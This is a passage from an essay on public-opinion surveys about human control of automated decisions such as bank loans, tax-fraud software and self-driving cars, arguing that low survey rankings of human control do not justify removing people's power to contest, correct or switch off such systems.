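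These doubts would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could tell some participants that an officer corrects more errors than she adds, tell others that she adds more than she corrects, and give the rest no information. If doubts about the officer lower people's ranking of human control, participants who learn of her good record should value her oversight much more. The uninformed group's answers would also show what people assume about human reviewers, which most surveys don't show.

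### People would rather hold an institution responsible

Few people want to supervise a bank's software themselves. They may prefer a regulator that inspects it, a court that hears complaints and a company that compensates people for its mistakes. If so, accountability should rank above human control, and it often does. Germans cared more about the tax authority's promise to take responsibility for false accusations than about any other feature of the software. In Britain, people cared more about being able to appeal than about giving humans a larger share of the decision.

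Low trust in institutions seems to count against this explanation, but as Whittaker puts it, distrust has not reduced the demand for action. In the Third Way poll, 30% of voters thought the federal government was best suited to regulate AI and other technology, and 21% named state and local governments. Only 7% trusted technology companies to set their own child-safety policies, but just 5% said that AI needs no regulation. Distrust of companies may even be a reason to want someone with legal power over them.

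A better objection is that people don't always want to leave oversight to an institution. When the same poll asked who should be mainly responsible for keeping children safe online, 52% of voters chose parents and 37% wanted the government to set basic safety standards for companies. People may prefer to do the oversight themselves when they know the person at risk and are able to act. Parents can step in when a child is using a phone, but applicants can't step in when a bank's computer is assessing them.

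Researchers could offer people equally expensive protections, such as a personal review by an officer, regular audits by an independent regulator, or guaranteed compensation for errors. They could also vary whether the regulator had ever punished a bank. If people chose the audits only when the regulator had a record of enforcement, their support for audits would depend on trust in the regulator, so setting up an agency might not satisfy them.

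### Control is abstract, and the stakes vary

People can picture a child talking to an online predator or a grandmother losing her savings to a scam much more easily than a loss of human control. Voters in the Third Way poll worried most about children and online predators, and scams against older people also ranked near the top. The pace of AI development ranked in the bottom half of the list, and competition with China came last.

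Abstract worries may also fade when a choice offers a definite benefit. In Radboud University's *People are open to algorithms if they benefit from them*, Schaap says that people's general objections to algorithms "suddenly fall away" in concrete situations, where they focus on what they could gain. Schaap was commenting on earlier experiments, but the explanation also fits the later ones on investing, in which profit mattered far more than control.

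Abstract wording alone can't explain why human control often ranks below "safety", "privacy" and "accountability", because those terms are abstract too. Part of the reason may be that people can think of an example of unsafe AI more quickly than an example of uncontrolled AI. Researchers could test this by comparing rankings across all four combinations of abstract and concrete wording for control and safety. The concrete version of "human control" could be "someone can cancel a wrongful refusal", and the concrete version of "safety" could be "nobody gets a loan that ruins them".

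People want more human involvement when the stakes are higher. In Pew's survey, for example, far fewer Americans accepted unreviewed AI for insurance decisions than for translations. But higher stakes also make safety more important, so control can matter more and still fall in the ranking. Suppose someone gives control 2 points and safety 1 for film recommendations, but gives control 5 and safety 9 for a car. Control matters more to this person in the car, but it ranks second instead of first.

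This may partly explain why human control came tenth for self-driving cars in the German survey, even though lives are at stake on the road. The stakes also matter. In Schaap and Bosse's dating experiment, where nobody's safety was in question, people put control ahead of accuracy. A survey could separate these effects by asking the same people to both rate and rank control in several situations. If control's rating rose with the stakes while its rank fell, a low rank would not be a sign of indifference.

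### Surveys as a guide to AI policy

Several of these explanations depend on how researchers designed their surveys. Tahaei, Wilkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Surveys Considered Harmful?*, argue that this is a general weakness of using surveys to guide AI policy. They reviewed 44 papers that reported public surveys on AI. In 38 of them, participants had given no feedback on the survey's design. Only six papers had an author from the Global South. Fourteen claimed representative samples, but they used "representative" inconsistently.

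Survey respondents usually have no way to object to the wording, for example if they think "autonomy" is a poor name for a bank officer's veto. National averages can also be wrong about small groups. Tahaei and colleagues cite British health surveys in which one agency reported that 1% of Bangladeshi women smoked and another 6%. A similar error about people on benefits, who are especially exposed to automated decisions, might not change a national result enough for anyone to notice.

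They also refer to Sherry Arnstein's "ladder" of citizen participation, which has eight rungs from the least public involvement to the most. Attitude surveys belong on the fourth rung, "consultation". Asking people for their views is a legitimate step, but by itself it gives them no part in the decision. Tahaei and colleagues would rather have researchers design surveys with the communities they study.

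Dreksler and colleagues view surveys more favourably, as one way for people affected by AI to be heard and as a way to monitor effects that are otherwise hard to measure. But they find too few good studies that track opinion over time and too little use of tested questions. They point out that what people think about something differs from how they feel about it, and that neither translates directly into what they do.

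Opinions about who should decide can also shift quickly. Kramer and colleagues had participants read a short article about matching kidney donors with patients, which said that either computers or people could direct the process. On average, participants moved about half a point towards computers on a five-point scale. If a government cut back human oversight because of one survey, opinion might change before the new rules took effect.

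### Whether a low rank justifies weaker oversight

There is a reasonable case that the bank should spend its money on accuracy if its customers care much more about accurate decisions than about an officer's involvement. Human review costs money and takes time, and customers ultimately bear both the expense and the delay. An officer who overturns too many correct decisions also makes the system less safe. Requiring that officer's approval would therefore reduce safety, which people ranked first, to increase human control, which they ranked eighth. Experts who insisted on it anyway would be putting their own priorities ahead of the public's.

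This argument's weakness is that a ranking doesn't show what extra spending on each priority would achieve. Suppose the bank has £100,000 to spend. Its software is already well tested, so further testing would prevent only 20 wrongful refusals a year, while an appeals desk would reverse 300. A customer who ranks safety first and human control last should still want the appeals desk. To justify weaker oversight, the bank would need to know what each measure achieves, which a customer survey can't show.

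Somebody also has to measure the software's accuracy and notice if it gets worse. If the bank cut that work because people prefer safety, those people would lose their best evidence that the software was safe.

Majority preferences also carry less weight when a decision harms one person. For 14% of the Germans in the tax-fraud experiment, nothing made up for the lack of human supervision. If software wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person needs a way to challenge the decision, even if most people who never had the problem would prefer a faster service. Courts and appeals exist partly to protect people the majority has no reason to think about.

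The kind of control also matters. The lowest-ranked item in the German survey was a person's control over whether a self-driving car's decisions take effect. The survey did not ask about a regulator's power to take the cars off the road, which Americans strongly support in general terms, so the low ranking does not justify removing that power.

High support would be an equally poor reason to keep a particular form of oversight. In another experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, people who could modify the model's forecasts were more satisfied and more likely to believe that the model forecast better than they did. A bank could exploit this by giving applicants a button that barely affects their score.

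A low rank is therefore a good reason to ask whether officers should approve every decision, especially if tests show that they catch few errors. The bank could replace routine approval with better testing and appeals that people can win, and its customers might well prefer that. But the rankings are no reason to take away anyone's power to contest a decision, correct the software or switch it off.
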